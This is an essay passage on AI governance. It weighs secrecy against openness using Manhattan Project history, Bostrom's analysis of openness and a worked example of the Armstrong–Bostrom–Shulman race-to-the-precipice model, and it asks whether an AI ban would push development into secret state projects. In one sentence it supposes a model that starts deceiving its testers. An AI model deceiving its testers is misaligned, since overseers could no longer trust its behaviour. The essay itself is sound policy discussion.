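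Secrecy may have had more effect on Germany. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result with their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

But the Americans knew just as little about Germany. Many of them joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The German army had decided by 1942 that it could not build one in time for the war, but the Allies did not confirm that there was no German bomb until late 1944, so they spent more than two years racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb, so the project had become hard to stop even for people who knew they were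 no longer in a race.

Secrecy also created a more ordinary danger. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that a colleague visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found the staff storing uranium in water. The army had not told them what the uranium was for, and they did not know that a large enough quantity in water could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos told the army that it could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger, and the army relented.

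Oak Ridge is the best evidence that secrecy makes research more dangerous, because the staff's ignorance would have directly caused the accident. AI researchers could make a similar mistake if an engineer could not tell colleagues on another floor that a model had started deceiving its testers. But Oak Ridge fixed the problem by informing people inside the project, without publishing anything.

### The plans for international control

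In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, because he expected secrecy to start an arms race after the war. They refused, and agreed to have Bohr watched to make sure he leaked nothing.

In March 1946, American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that an international authority should own the uranium mines and the dangerous nuclear plants. They did not think inspectors could police plants owned by rival governments, since a plant can serve both peaceful and military purposes. Under their proposal, anyone else found running a dangerous plant would be in violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. The draft treaty on superintelligence would similarly gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Any large collection of chips outside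 them would break the rules, whatever its owner said it was doing.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added penalties that no country could veto, and the plan let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Neither side would move first, and the talks failed. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that the penalties doomed the plan but that Stalin, who was already building a bomb, would almost certainly have rejected it anyway.

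An AI agreement would face the same argument about who goes first, with the United States again in the lead. But a halt to AI training is easier to reverse than disarmament. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors keep checking that idle chips are switched off. If one side cheated, the other could switch its chips back on the same day, so the two sides would need less trust in each other than Truman and Stalin would have needed.

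### Bostrom on openness

Bohr thought openness would prevent a race, but Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks some kinds of openness could make a race worse. He evaluates openness by its effect on two problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls the AI to use it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry is that open research removes the leading project's advantage. If everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in how much compute and data they have, so more of them end up close to the front. In an example from the 2016 version of his paper, a team needs six more months to make a finished AI safe. The team can take that time if it has a year's lead, but if its lead is only a few weeks, a less careful team will overtake it. The same applies if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times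 slower than the unsafe one.

On the other side, he argues that outsiders may improve safety more than performance. A team soon notices if its AI performs badly, but it can go on believing the AI is safe until something goes wrong, so safety depends more on critics who don't share the team's hopes. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, which is partly why Musk and others founded OpenAI.

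He concludes that more openness would probably do good in the near term, but that openness about science and code could become dangerous shortly before superintelligence arrives. A company could publish now and stop later. But he points out that a promise to share is worth little if the company can withdraw it as soon as sharing works against its interests.

This analysis partly supports the objection to a ban and partly weakens it. A secret project would have few outside critics, which is bad, but if it had a long lead it could take the time to be careful. Under a ban, a government that had to hide from inspectors as well as rivals would probably be in more of a hurry.

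### A model in which knowledge adds risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first AI changes when the teams know more about one another. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

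A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. One team's capability is 1.4 and the other's is 1.0.

- **Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.** Each has a 50% chance of winning as far as it can tell. If it cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise to about 50.5%, but its AI would then fail 1% of the time, so its overall chance of success would be slightly below 50%. Both teams choose complete safety, and there is no risk of disaster.
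- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice in this case is a safety level equal to half the team's capability. The stronger team chooses 0.7 and wins, with a 30% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team cuts its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. Its score is then 1.0, which the weaker team could not beat even without any precautions. The risk of disaster is 60%.

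The average risk over all possible capabilities is 0 when nobody knows anything. When each team knows its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. When both know everything, the winner's safety is its lead d, or 1 if the lead is larger than that. The risk is the average of 1 − d over leads below 1:

∫₀¹ (1 − d)(2 − d)/2 dd = 5/12

The formulas in the paper give these results for other cases with the same maximum capability:

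| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge never lowers the risk in these cases, but enmity and the number of teams matter more, so inspections could still reduce the risk if they built trust. If two secret projects each know only their own capability, the risk is 33%. Inspections that revealed everything would raise it to 42%, but if they also built enough trust to halve the enmity, the risk would fall to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

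The model also gives little support to the claim that secret research is worse than open research. Its estimated risk is 33% with two secret projects and 67% with an open race between five companies. If publishing methods lets more teams compete, openness can be more dangerous than secrecy.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that somebody will build the AI, so it cannot show the benefit of a ban that works. It also assumes that the teams judge the odds correctly, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. A team that wrongly believes a rival is right behind it may drop its precautions just as a team with a real rival would, and in that case accurate information would make the team safer.

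### Different kinds of openness

Arguments for and against "open AI" often go wrong because people can be open about very different things:

- **Methods.** Published algorithms and code let more teams compete and shorten the leader's lead. They would also help a hidden project, as the table of training times shows.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the finished model without training it, and the developer cannot take them back. Bostrom wrote mainly about code, but his worry about close competition applies even more strongly to weights.
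- **Capabilities.** If people know what AI can do, they can prepare for it. Bostrom adds that rivals may race harder, and that a government can see more easily when to take over a leading project. Openness of this kind could therefore help to create the state projects that opponents of a ban fear.
- **Safety.** Bostrom thinks that sharing safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much about everything else.

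A ban on human-level AI would require openness about chips and capabilities, at least towards inspectors, so supporters of a ban can agree with much of the case for openness. They disagree most sharply with people who want to publish methods and weights, because a ban would work better if dangerous methods stayed unpublished.

### Secrecy without a ban

Much of what companies do is already secret, although the objection contrasts their open research with secret military research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that OpenAI published detailed information about the design, training and data of its model GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how a model's abilities depend on compute and data. It calls for a return to that practice. As of December 2026, the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and the attack on Hugging Face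 showed that AI can do damage before any customer has used it.

Governments are also pursuing advanced AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discussed how the United States could protect a national project to build superintelligence from spies and sabotage. It warned that the project would depend on chips made largely in Taiwan and on parts that China might have tampered with, and that moving production to the United States would take years, but it did not treat these problems as a reason to abandon the idea.

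If secret state projects are likely with or without a ban, a ban can be blamed only for the additional ones. It would also remove much of what these projects depend on. A military project today can hire people companies have trained, buy chips companies have paid to develop, and read whatever researchers still publish. Scientists at Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, could still read the world's medical journals because the ban on biological weapons did not cover medicine.

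A rough calculation shows how dangerous secret projects would have to be for a ban to increase the risk of disaster. Suppose human-level AI built by today's companies would carry a 10% risk of disaster. Suppose also that under a ban there is a 20% chance that a secret project builds it anyway, with three times the risk. The ban then reduces the overall risk to 6%, so it is still worth having. The secret project's risk would have to exceed 50% before the ban made a disaster more likely. But if secret projects had a 50% chance of success, a risk above 20% would be enough.

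This calculation counts only disasters, but someone who fears displacement also has to worry about a secret project that succeeds. Only one government would then have human-level AI. It could replace its soldiers, tax collectors and censors before its citizens knew this was possible, which is close to what Drago and Laine feared. Companies that sell AI to everyone at least spread some of the power.

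So the objection is strongest against a ban meant to prevent political displacement. Someone with that aim should be reluctant to accept a ban without inspections, even if no better one is available, because it would hold back companies and leave the development of human-level AI to whichever government was best at keeping secrets.
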